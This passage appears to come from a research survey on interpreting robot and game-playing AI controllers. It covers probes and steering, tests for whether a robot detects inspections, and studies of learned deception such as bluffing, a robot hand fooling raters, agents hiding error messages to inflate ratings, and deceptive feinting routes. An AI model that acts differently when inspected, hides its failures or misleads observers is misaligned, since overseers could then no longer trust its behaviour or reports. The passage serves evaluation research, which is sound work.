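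The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that were active around the cheese's location. To see what these 11 channels contribute, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not entirely, through the information they carry about where the cheese is.

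The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, which often made it walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading directly to a target square, so that distant squares wouldn't score lower just for being distant. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either, which shows that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

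The edits are less reliable than those averages suggest. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.695 has about a 2.6% chance of completing a ten-step route without a mistake. At 0.647, the chance is about 1.3%. The edits also worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner, where the agent tended to go anyway.

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal, but a more cautious description is that they represent where the cheese is. An agent that feared cheese would need the same information, and its channels might look identical. The cheese counts as a goal because the agent goes towards the location represented in these channels, which we learn from its behaviour. The steering experiments fit this reading. The researchers calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference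 made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it couldn't see it, but adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to go for it.

The goal of reaching the corner was harder to find in the network. The researchers identified no channels for it, but they found a change to the activations that made the agent more likely to go there. Applying that change in reverse didn't make it less likely. This goal would interest an evaluator more because nobody intended it, but the internal evidence for it is much weaker than the behavioural evidence.

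### Finding the right concepts

In all these studies, people who knew the game guessed what to look for. Bush and colleagues guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of directions attached to squares, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would store future moves on the squares involved. Both guesses were good, but it would be harder to guess what to look for in a system that works in a real warehouse, where there is no agreed list of legal moves.

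AI systems can now do some of the work of guessing which concepts to probe for. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of six AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed internal plans. The team had no internet access and didn't receive the earlier paper by Bush and colleagues, who included Chung. On average, it recovered 75.8% of that paper's 11 main findings. It was better at reading concepts with probes than at using them to change behaviour, and it didn't discover that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. Other research systems built on the same language models recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, partly because early on they chose unsuitable concepts to probe. The models may have encountered the Bush paper in training, since it had been public for more than a year, but the other systems' weak results suggest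 that this wasn't enough by itself to recover most of the findings.

Researchers can also extract concepts without specifying them in advance. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained a simpler substitute for each part of the network, which expresses that part's computation using thousands of *sparse features*. Only a few features are active on any square, which makes them easier to interpret than the original activations. The researchers then worked out what a feature represented by looking at the positions that activated it. Similar methods exist for robot policies.

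In their main example, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers activated it on h7, as if a rook protected the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. A more surprising feature detected White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing that feature raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. The researchers think that the pawn made the network give too much weight to defence, an effect that people would have been unlikely to probe for in advance.

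They also compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves in many positions. Only about 7% of the features in the two lists combined appeared in both, so the network seems to assess the two moves largely separately. This fits Cruz's evidence that it considers more than one line of play.

People still have to interpret the features, and their descriptions often match only loosely. Lin and colleagues label one feature as a threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen. When the feature was active, a threat matching their written rule was present 67% of the time, but the feature was active for only 10% of such threats. Other features had no clear meaning. An evaluator searching a robot's features for one labelled "inspection" could miss the concept if the network had split it into several narrower ones.

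None of these experiments tested for a concealed goal. The aims of Sokoban and chess are already known, and Langosco and colleagues had observed the maze agent's tendency to head for the corner before anyone examined the network's internals. A proper test would resemble the backdoor benchmarks but use networks with hidden goals, which testers would have to identify from the activations.

The probes used on the Sokoban agent would be hard to apply in such a test because their labels came from what the agent later did. Suppose an evaluator has recorded the warehouse robot only during inspections. No recording shows it passing a person at full speed, so a probe has no examples of that plan to learn from. If the evaluator also has recordings with the beacon off, the probe is easy to train, but those recordings already show the behaviour.

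A probe could still help explain *why* the robot slows down. The evaluator could train it to predict the robot's speed on each patch of floor ahead, then watch the probe's predictions during an inspection as a person comes into view. If the predicted speed near the person started high and dropped before the robot got there, the robot might have considered driving fast and rejected it, much as the Sokoban agent abandons a blocked route. But a late habit can also replace an earlier choice, as in the forgotten chess puzzles, and that could produce the same drop. To distinguish the two, the evaluator would have to edit the robot's prediction of a deduction, if it has one, and check whether the planned speed stayed high.

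## Reading what a robot controller represents about its situation

The labels for a probe that detects whether the warehouse robot registers an inspection come from the inspection log. The evaluator therefore doesn't need recordings of the robot speeding past people, which a probe for the robot's plans requires. The evaluator still has to record some ordinary deliveries, but the aisles can be empty.

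Situational awareness in a controller could be as simple as keeping track of how slippery the floor is. Researchers have good evidence that controllers track friction, weight and size and act on the result, but much less evidence that they track anything like whether they are being tested.

### Inferring the physics from recent movement

Robots often learn in simulators, and a policy that suits one simulated world can easily fail in the real one. Developers therefore vary properties such as friction, weight and motor strength between simulated rollouts, a technique called *domain randomisation*. The policy isn't given these values, but a policy with memory can infer them from how its body and the objects around it respond, which helps it get more reward.

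In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's robotics team looked for such estimates in the memory of a policy that turns a cube with a mechanical hand. They trained a small network to predict from that memory whether a physical property was above or below its average. At the start of a rollout, the predictions were close to the 50% accuracy of guessing. Within seconds, accuracy rose above 80% for the cube's size but stayed at 50–60% for its mass. The team suggests that mass matters less here because the policy flips the cube slowly. Another of their policies, which tosses a block to flip it, held more information about mass.

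Even the estimate of size was coarse. When the predictor chose among eight equal ranges, its uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2, which is equivalent to narrowing eight ranges to four.

An untrained network with memory also retains traces of recent observations, so the 80% figure alone doesn't show that the policy learned to estimate size. Comparing block-turning policies is more informative. Accuracy for size rose from 68% for the policy trained in the least varied simulations to 83% for the one trained in the most varied. But the policies with more varied simulations also trained for longer, so variety may not explain the whole increase.

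To test whether the cube policy used its memory, the team wiped it during simulated trials, after the tenth and thirtieth flips. By the end of an undisturbed trial, a flip took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. After a wipe, flips slowed sharply and then sped up again. When the team changed the physics and left the memory intact, flips also slowed, and the hand failed more often than after a wipe. We would expect this if the policy was acting on an outdated estimate of the physics.

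In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) gave a four-legged robot a separate component to estimate its situation. In simulation, they trained a walking policy that received 17 facts about its surroundings and its body, such as friction and the strength of each motor, compressed into eight numbers. They then trained a second network to estimate those eight numbers from the last half second of movement. This is possible because the difference between how a leg is commanded to move and how it actually moves depends on things like load and friction.

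| Controller, tested in simulation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| Estimates the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| Trained without any such numbers | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical properties themselves | 56.5% |
| Trained with the eight numbers, then tested without an estimate | 52.1% |

The gap between 73.5% and 52.1% overstates the benefit of the estimate, because a policy trained to rely on an input will do badly without it. The policy trained without the numbers is a fairer comparison. Estimating the physical properties directly gave a poor result. Kumar and colleagues point out that the eight numbers don't have to describe the world correctly as long as they lead to the right action, so a controller's internal estimate of its situation may not correspond to anything that has a name.

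The researchers also wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic and sent it across an oily plastic sheet. In the trial they plotted, two of the eight numbers changed when the robot began to slip. Both stayed changed after it had recovered its normal gait, while the floor was still slippery.

This approach is now common enough that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from October, has a name for it, *implicit estimation*. Some newer controllers also act to gather information. *Poke and Strike* (2025) trains policies to make exploratory movements that reveal an object's physical properties when the movements the task requires would reveal too little.

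A controller that infers physics could, as a side effect, carry information about whether it is in a simulator. In the *RMA* study, for example, the simulator changed its physical properties at random during training, with a probability of 0.004 per step. At 100 steps a second, that is a change every 2.5 seconds on average, and real floors don't change this way. This controller could hardly detect the pattern because it uses only the last half second of data, but one with a longer memory might. Even then, the information might not affect its behaviour, since a policy trained only in simulation has never been rewarded for acting differently outside it.

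### Why tools for language models carry over badly

The walking robot's estimate is easy to examine because its designers built a place for it, which VLA models lack. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, give two reasons why methods developed for language models don't transfer well to VLA models. First, a VLA model outputs no words that could help researchers name a pattern. Second, checking a guess is harder, because researchers have to run the whole task to find out whether a slightly different motor command is just noise or could ruin a grasp many steps later.

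Their own method starts from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few active *features* from a long list, much like the sparse features of the chess network. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps only the largest values, about 64 per input here, and sets the rest to zero. The list z holds the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. For OpenVLA, one of the two models in the study, the autoencoder turned 4,096 activations into 32,768 possible features.

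Jin and colleagues first checked whether the robot still worked when they replaced one layer's activations with the reconstruction. On simulated tasks with a robot arm, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to between 0% and 35%, depending on the layer. The other model, π0.5, succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer tested. The usual measure of reconstruction quality, the share of variance explained, did not predict OpenVLA's failures. At one OpenVLA layer, the reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the robot never succeeded.

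The researchers attribute the difference to how the models produce movements. OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from 256 fixed steps, so a small error can change the choice, and the errors build up until the arm stalls. π0.5 produces smooth stretches of movement that tolerate small errors. Whatever the cause, the failure means an evaluator can't assume a nearly perfect reconstruction contains everything that matters, because a signal for "inspection" could easily be in the missing 0.1%.

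### Finding features through events in the motion

Without words to name the features, Jin and colleagues looked for features whose activity changed at important moments in a task:

1. A program finds the smallest set of points on the gripper's path such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. There were about four to seven of these points per rollout.
2. Another program groups similar points from the same task, using the camera images, the state of the arm and the time since the start. It discards groups that appear in fewer than half of the rollouts. The remaining groups are the *events*, such as reaching an object or releasing it.
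3. Each feature gets a score for how closely its activity around an event resembles a brief spike, a step up or a step down.
4. The researchers switch off the features with the highest scores, one at a time, and run the task again.

To switch off a feature, the researchers calculated how much doing so changed the autoencoder's reconstruction, then added only that difference to the original activations. This preserved whatever the imperfect reconstruction had missed.

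| Where the feature was | Change in success, features matched to events | Change in success, features most active over the whole task | Change in success, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | −19.2 points | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, part that processes images and text | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, part that produces movement | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

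In OpenVLA, matching features to events clearly helped to find ones that mattered. In the part of π0.5 that produces movement, switching off almost any strongly active feature stopped the robot from working, so such a failure is weak evidence of what the feature represents. In both OpenVLA and this part of π0.5, switching off features found on one task reduced success on other tasks by nearly the same amount. Many of the features therefore seem to be used for handling objects in general.

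Gentler edits were more informative. Making one feature 1.5 times as strong caused π0.5 to lift a bowl about 6 cm higher than usual, and editing another feature raised the lift by about 7 cm on a different task. The robot still succeeded every time. But the first feature came from the random sample, so the event scores weren't needed to find it.

This scoring method would be a poor way to find a feature that represents being tested. Such a feature would probably stay active throughout an inspection, and the method subtracts a feature's average activity around each event before looking for a spike or a step. The events are also defined only by the gripper's motion, so an inspector's arrival would not count as one unless it changed how the gripper moved. An evaluator could instead score the same features by how much their average activity differs between inspected and ordinary rollouts.

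### Information that a policy carries but doesn't use

Even if that score picked out a feature, the feature might have no effect on the robot's behaviour. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies on benchmark scenes, changing the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. The policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Two of the policies also ran on real robots, with similar results. Yet linear probes could read the new target almost perfectly from those two policies' activations.

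The probes took their input from the positions in the network that hold the instruction, and the instruction names the target, so a probe on the raw words would presumably do just as well. The result shows that the network had kept the word, but not that it had worked out which object to reach for. Jiang and colleagues say they haven't established what causes the failure.

The policies did use language. On tasks where the scene doesn't reveal the goal, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%. But when the scene and the instruction disagreed, the policies usually followed the scene. After further training on the robot tasks, π0.5's activations also varied more with the scene and less with the target than before.

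Telling a VLA robot that no inspection will take place today is therefore a weak test of whether it is sensitive to inspections, because it may drive as before either way. Also, if developers train such a model at the test site, it may behave well there only because it associates that scene with that behaviour.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, asked a similar question about the past. They studied Octo-Small, a VLA model that receives the current camera image and the previous one. A probe on its activations could predict the previous scene with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.389. But two images taken moments apart are nearly the same, so Liao and Cao removed the part of the previous scene that a linear probe could predict from the current image, and tried to predict the rest. The best of 81 versions of the probe then reached an R² of 0.019.

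They then replaced the activations for the previous image with those from an unrelated episode. This changed the robot's chosen movement more when the current image was completely black than when it was clear. In the first layer, the swap shifted the movement by 0.481 on their scale with a black image and by 0.356 with a clear one. Octo was therefore using the previous image in both cases, so their conclusion that it uses the past only as a fallback is stronger than these figures support. In another model, CronusVLA, blacking out the current image reduced the effect of the past. All of these tests used recorded images, and no robot carried out the chosen movements.

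Unlike the cube-turning hand, these models seem to retain very little about the past that isn't visible in the present. The probe could have missed a more abstract record, such as progress through a task. Still, if a model like Octo responds to tests, it is most likely responding to something in front of its camera.

An evaluator who looks for large changes in activations can miss important information. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found that reversing a direction word, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects on the movement predicted by the policy GR00T N1.7 but barely changed the overall pattern of activations. They also tested a fast approximation to activation patching. Its results closely matched those of real patching in GR00T (correlation 0.95) but were almost unrelated to them in π0.5 (correlation 0.09).

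### Steering along a probe's direction

Bush and colleagues steered the Sokoban agent with the weights of their probes, and Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did much the same with π0.5. They trained linear probes to predict features of the robot's behaviour, such as how it would grip an object. While the robot worked, they made the smallest change to the activations that would move the probe's output to a chosen value:

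change = (chosen value − current output) × w / ‖w‖²

Here w is the probe's list of weights and ‖w‖ is its length. If the output was already acceptable, they changed nothing.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grip a full coffee mug by its handle (real robot) | 14% | 46% | 74% |
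| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender (real robot) | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (real robot) | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The mug result is the most relevant here because the robot could already grip the handle but rarely did, and a small edit changed which grip it tended to use. An evaluator would want to change the warehouse robot's speed in the same way.

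*RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such edits can improve a robot's performance even when the direction they use is mislabelled. The researchers trained classifiers to tell activations in successful rollouts from those in failed ones, then steered π0.5 along the classifier's direction. Over 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar layouts or backgrounds, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, while steering along a random direction gave 44.0%. But the researchers chose whether to push forwards or backwards by trying it out, and in five of the twelve tasks that improved, as well as both tasks on a real robot, the helpful push was *towards* the activations that the classifier associated with failure. The direction therefore doesn't represent failure itself. Lei and colleagues suggest that it represents some factor that a task can have too much or too little of.

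### A probe for recognising a test

None of these studies trained a probe to tell tests from ordinary use, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment on a system without language. Buurmeijer and colleagues had recordings from both simulated and real robots but used them to predict positions and movements. Their probes predicted movements less accurately on the real recordings, which could just mean that real movements are noisier.

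For the warehouse robot, the evaluator would begin by recording activations during inspected and ordinary deliveries, with inspections assigned at random to different aisles, times and loads. The evaluator should train the probe on recordings from some days and test it on recordings from others. At ten observations a second, a one-minute rollout produces 600 nearly identical recordings. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score well just by recognising the rollout.

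Visual differences are the hardest part to control. Simulated images differ from real ones in grain, shadow and colour, and almost any image network, trained or not, will preserve enough of these differences for a probe to separate the two perfectly. Liao and Cao's subtraction partly solves this. The evaluator predicts the label from the current image alone, then checks whether the activations can predict the remaining error. But if the image alone fully predicts the label, there will be no error left to predict.

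The evaluator therefore also needs camera images that match across conditions. The robot could meet an inspector at the entrance in half of the rollouts, then drive down the same empty aisle in all of them. By the end of the aisle, the camera images are the same in both conditions, so a probe that can still tell the conditions apart must be using information that the network retained. No probe could do this for a policy without memory, because identical observations always produce identical activations. Such a policy can respond only to what it currently observes, and the evaluator can identify what that is by changing one thing in the scene at a time.

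The network might have retained only a trace of the inspector's yellow coat, rather than a representation of the inspection itself. The evaluator can test this by training the probe on inspections signalled by the coat and testing it on inspections signalled another way, such as by a code on the job sheet. The robot must have encountered both signals during its own training. Otherwise, the probe could fail simply because the robot never learned what the second signal meant.

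The last step is to edit the activations and measure the robot's speed near people. The evaluator should predict the result first, since choosing the direction afterwards, as in *RoboIRS*, would make a chance success more likely. During an inspection, pushing the activations towards "ordinary" should make the robot drive faster. During an ordinary delivery, pushing them towards "inspected" should slow it down. Neither effect should appear with several random directions of the same length, or with the direction for an unrelated fact, such as the colour of the floor. The robot also has to keep delivering its crates. The evaluator should run these tests in a simulator first, because Jin and colleagues warn that strong edits can make a real robot move violently.

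| Probe works with a new signal | Edit changes speed as predicted | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The network carries information about one signal, but the driving doesn't depend on it |
| No | Yes | A learned response to one signal |
| Yes | No | The network tracks inspections but doesn't use this when driving, or the edit missed the part that it uses |
| Yes | Yes | Situational awareness in the functional sense |

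A legged robot like the one in *RMA* would be an easy place to try the first step. It has no camera, so there are no visual differences to control, and its estimate of its situation consists of only eight numbers. Researchers could match the load and the floor as closely as possible, then test whether a probe can distinguish simulated walks from real ones. If it can, the controller carries information that separates testing from use. There would still be little reason to expect this information to change how the robot walks, since nothing in its training rewarded that.

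## Misleading others in games, robot groups and human-rated tasks

Training or selection has produced misleading behaviour in several systems without language, in settings where misleading others was rewarded. As with the warehouse robot's learned response to the beacon, the behaviour alone doesn't show that the system takes account of what the other party can see or believe.

### Robots that stopped advertising food

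In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved controllers for simulated robots that searched a three-metre-square arena for food. The food and a poison source gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each time step at the food and lost one for each at the poison. Robots could also switch on, without penalty, a blue light that the others could see. Only eight of a group's ten robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food might lose its place.

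For each of four conditions, the researchers did 20 runs of 500 generations. When groups consisted of identical robots and the best groups reproduced, the robots evolved useful signals, lighting up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. When groups consisted of unrelated robots and the best individuals reproduced, the robots tended to light up far from the food in every run. Other robots still tended to approach blue light in 17 of the 20 runs, and these groups performed worse than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

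Floreano and colleagues interpret the robots' flashing far from food as a deceptive strategy that reduced competition at the food. But it may not have evolved as a lure. The robots began by flashing at random, and selection may have removed only the flashing near food.

A follow-up experiment gives this reading some support. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) compared robots that had to flash at random with robots whose flashing could evolve. They measured how well blue light indicated the direction of food, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Even random flashing was informative, because robots gathered at the food and more light came from there. When flashing could evolve, the measure peaked in generation 16 at about 0.12, the value we would get if the food lay in the brightest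 quarter of a robot's view 52% of the time and in each other quarter 16% of the time. The measure then fell steeply until generation 46, as robots stopped lighting up near food.

The robots as a group never completely stopped lighting up near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up there, but 11.2% did more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues think this behavior persisted because selection against it weakened. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that still lit up near food lost less by doing so. The correlation behind this explanation is weak, averaging 0.13, and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

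The controllers couldn't have represented what competitors saw, even though it affected which robots reproduced. Each controller consisted of 33 connections running directly from the sensors to the two tracks and the light, and the sensors registered only red light, blue light and the colour of the floor. If someone had covered the other robots' cameras during a trial, a robot at the food couldn't have detected it. Over many generations, though, covering the cameras should have removed the pressure to switch off the light, because the light would no longer have attracted competitors.

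### Why good players bluff

A card game small enough to solve by hand shows that bluffing needn't be a deliberate attempt to deceive, even though it looks like one. Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only she sees it. She can bet one more chip or show the card immediately. If she bets, Ben can fold, which gives her the pot, or match the bet and see the card.

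If Ann bets only on winning cards, Ben learns to fold whenever she bets, and she breaks even. She also breaks even if she bets on every card, because he learns to match every bet. Her best strategy is to bet on all the winning cards and a third of the losing ones, so that a quarter of her bets are bluffs. Matching a bet then wins Ben three chips a quarter of the time and loses him one chip otherwise, so he gains the same on average by matching as by folding. Ann gains an average of a third of a chip per hand, whatever he does. If Ben matches two thirds of her bets, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes the pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*.

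A program can learn this strategy without having any goal about Ben's beliefs. It only has to make an action more likely when that action has a higher payoff than the program's average. At the equilibrium, Ben can know that exactly one in four of Ann's bets is a bluff and still not profit from it, because he can't tell which bets are the bluffs.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of learning to train DeepNash. In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces and can see where the opponent's pieces are but not their ranks. A higher rank captures a lower one, except that the weak Spy captures the top-ranked 10 if the Spy attacks first. DeepNash learned by playing against itself. Simple versions of this training tend to cycle between strategies. For example, Ann bluffs more, so Ben matches more,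 so Ann bluffs less, and so on. To prevent that, the researchers penalised the policy for moving away from a reference policy, let learning settle, made the result the new reference, and repeated.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego matches against strong human players. In one match, it chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a piece of rank 2, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost it to the Scout. In another match, the opponent apparently took DeepNash's real 10 for a bluff and lost an 8 attacking it. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer would. They picked these cases as illustrations and don't report how often DeepNash bluffs.

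Unlike the foraging robots, DeepNash receives information about what its opponent knows. Its input records which of its own pieces have moved or been revealed, and this seems to affect its play. In one position, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but its opponent had seen none of its remaining pieces, and DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. In another, it passed up capturing a 6, probably because doing so would have revealed its 9. DeepNash has no separate model of its opponent's beliefs, and these examples can be explained without one.

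Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, also learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself. Before each decision, it calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give away the real one. This calculation depends on what opponents can't see, but its purpose is to win chips, and an opponent's false belief is useful only if it helps do that.

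### Behaviour that looks good to a rater

When people judge a system's behaviour, their ratings can play the same role as Ben's chips. In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and Ray described a simulated robot hand that learned from people's choices between short video clips. It was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters had one camera angle and couldn't judge depth well, so the researchers added thick lines to the scene as a depth cue.

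Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out when this kind of training produces misleading behaviour. They assume that the system sees everything relevant and the rater sees only part of it. The rater imagines the courses of events that could have produced what they saw, and judges the average:

apparent value = Σ (rater's probability for a course of events × its true value)

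If training treats the ratings as though the rater had seen everything, it maximises apparent value instead of true value.

Their main example is an agent that installs software, but it is a small decision problem with four actions and would work equally well for a robot. The agent first installs some drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second program, which earns 10 more points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and we suppose that a hidden failure loses 1 point more than an open one. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows nothing after the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure, and we suppose the rater considers these equally likely.

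| What happened after the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Second program installed | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | 1 | −2 |

A hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it is rated higher than an open failure because the rater gives the agent the benefit of the doubt half the time. If installation succeeds half the time, an agent that shows its errors averages 3.5 points in both true value and ratings. An agent that hides them averages 3 points in true value but 4.5 in ratings, so training on the ratings favors hiding errors.

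Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if raters overestimate its value by more on average and its apparent value is higher. In the example, raters overestimate the hiding agent by 1.5 points and do not overestimate the open one.

A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive, because a silent log looks worse than an open error once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. But suspicion can cause a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. Suppose the rater puts the chance at 90%, while installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after the drivers, but stopping has an apparent value of −4.4. Trying openly, and usually failing, averages −2.5, so training selects an attempt whose main benefit is to show that the agent isn't hiding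 anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, and maximising the ratings leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must have at least one of the two problems.

The proof uses an idealised rater and the experiments use a simulated one, so we can't infer from them how often real raters cause this. The simulated results did match the theory. In the installation example, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the predicted level of suspicion.

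Neither the simulated hand nor the installation agent needs information about the rater. The installation agent's best policy depends on how suspicious the rater is, but the agent doesn't receive that as an input, so after training it will hide errors from trusting and suspicious raters alike. An evaluator can still measure how much raters overestimate performance. For the hand, raters would score clips from the usual camera, and the evaluator would compare their scores with the simulator's record of whether the fingers ever touched the ball.

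### Hiding a destination

A moving robot can also mislead through its route. To measure this, an evaluator needs a model of an observer who guesses the destination from the path so far, a task known as *goal recognition*. One such model serves as a benchmark in Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. The observer starts with a probability for each possible goal, based on past visits, and updates it after every step by assuming

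P(step to square v, if the goal is g) ∝ exp(−β × distance from v to g)

A higher β means that the observer expects more direct routes.

Suppose a robot on an open grid is going to A, which is three columns to its left and four rows up. B is three columns to its right and four rows up. The observer initially considers A and B equally likely, and β is 1. A step left, towards A and away from B, multiplies the odds on A by about 7.4, and a step right divides them by the same factor. On the routes below, a step up from the starting column, or from any column to its right, leaves the odds unchanged.

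| Route to A | Steps | Probability of A after two steps | Steps left when A first looks likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 3, up 4 | 7 | 98% | 6 |
| Up 4, left 3 | 7 | 50% | 2 |
| Right 2, up 4, left 5 | 11 | 2% | 2 |

The route that starts by going up hides the real goal, while the route that starts by going right shows a false one. The probability of the real goal separates both from the direct route, but the evaluator should also measure the observer's uncertainty to tell them apart. After two steps of the hiding route, that uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum for two goals. After two steps to the right, it is 0.13 bits, because the observer is confident and wrong. The false-goal route resembles spoofing in financial markets, where a trader places orders with no intention of filling them. *AI Deception* uses the term "sustained deception" for cases where a receiver's belief keeps diverging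 from reality over many steps to the sender's benefit. The number of steps for which B looks more likely is a simple measure of how long the deception lasts.

These measures describe the effect on an observer but can't establish why the robot chose the route. The route that hides the goal is one of 35 shortest routes to A, so a robot that ignored observers could easily take it. The four extra steps on the false-goal route do need an explanation, but it could be something other than deception, such as avoiding a wet floor. The scores also depend on the imagined observer. Someone who knew that this robot often feinted would interpret a step to the right quite differently.

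### Predicting an agent with false beliefs

Researchers can also train a network to be the observer. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) did this in *Machine Theory of Mind* with a network called ToMnet. One part summarises how an agent behaved in past rollouts, another summarises what it has done in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. After training on many agents, ToMnet can make predictions about new ones from brief observations.

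The test for false beliefs used agents that had a memory and could see two squares in every direction. Each agent had to visit a marked square before collecting its favourite object. When it reached the marked square, the objects in the maze sometimes swapped places. An agent that could see the swap became much less likely to go back to where the object had been. If the swap happened out of sight, the agent's next move didn't change, so it headed for the object's old location. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including the swap, but it still predicted that agents would act on outdated information. Its predictions were less clear-cut than the agents' behaviour because it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect.

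ToMnet made much the same predictions even when it had never seen a swap in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues found this surprising, but ToMnet may simply have learned that an agent's next move depends on where the agent has been and what is within two squares of it. This would be enough to predict the mistaken moves without representing a belief. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) also describes the test as fairly undemanding and introduces a harder one, in which the observer must recall what each area looked like when the agent last visited it.

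A version of ToMnet trained on agents with different fields of view gives stronger evidence. It had to infer from past behaviour how far each agent could see, and it correctly predicted that short-sighted agents would miss more swaps. It could easily tell blind agents from those with a 3-by-3 view, but could barely tell a 7-by-7 view from a 9-by-9 one.

Later networks extend the idea. *ToMCAT* (2025) applies it to teams, predicting several kinds of agent from the viewpoints of different observers. Doering and colleagues trained a network on simulated pedestrians who chose among 24 places and sometimes wrongly believed that one was closed. The network keeps its estimates of beliefs and preferences separate, so a researcher can edit one without changing the other. Editing the belief estimate to mark a place as closed made the network less likely to predict a visit there, though the effect wasn't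 simple.

An evaluator could use such a network to predict what a robot will do after missing an event. Doering and colleagues' version would be hard to train for that purpose because it learned from the pedestrians' true beliefs, which the simulator supplied. It also assumes that agents take nearly the shortest route to their goals. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial routing would break the link between path and goal, so their network isn't built for robots that feint.

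### Changing only what the observer knows

If a system misleads an observer because of what the observer knows, then changing only that knowledge should change the system's behaviour. To test this, the observer must stay in place with the same power to help or hinder, and the task must stay the same.

Suppose a rival tries to reach the destination of the robot going to A first and block it, and the robot usually feints towards B. As a test, the evaluator should let the rival read the robot's job sheet at the start, in view of the robot. A feint then achieves nothing but still adds four steps. As a control, the rival reads a blank sheet, which is just as unusual but reveals nothing. Removing the rival is a poor test because it removes the threat along with the observer.

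| | Fixed habit of feinting | Rule: feint when a rival is present | Tracks what the rival knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | Feints | Goes straight | Goes straight |
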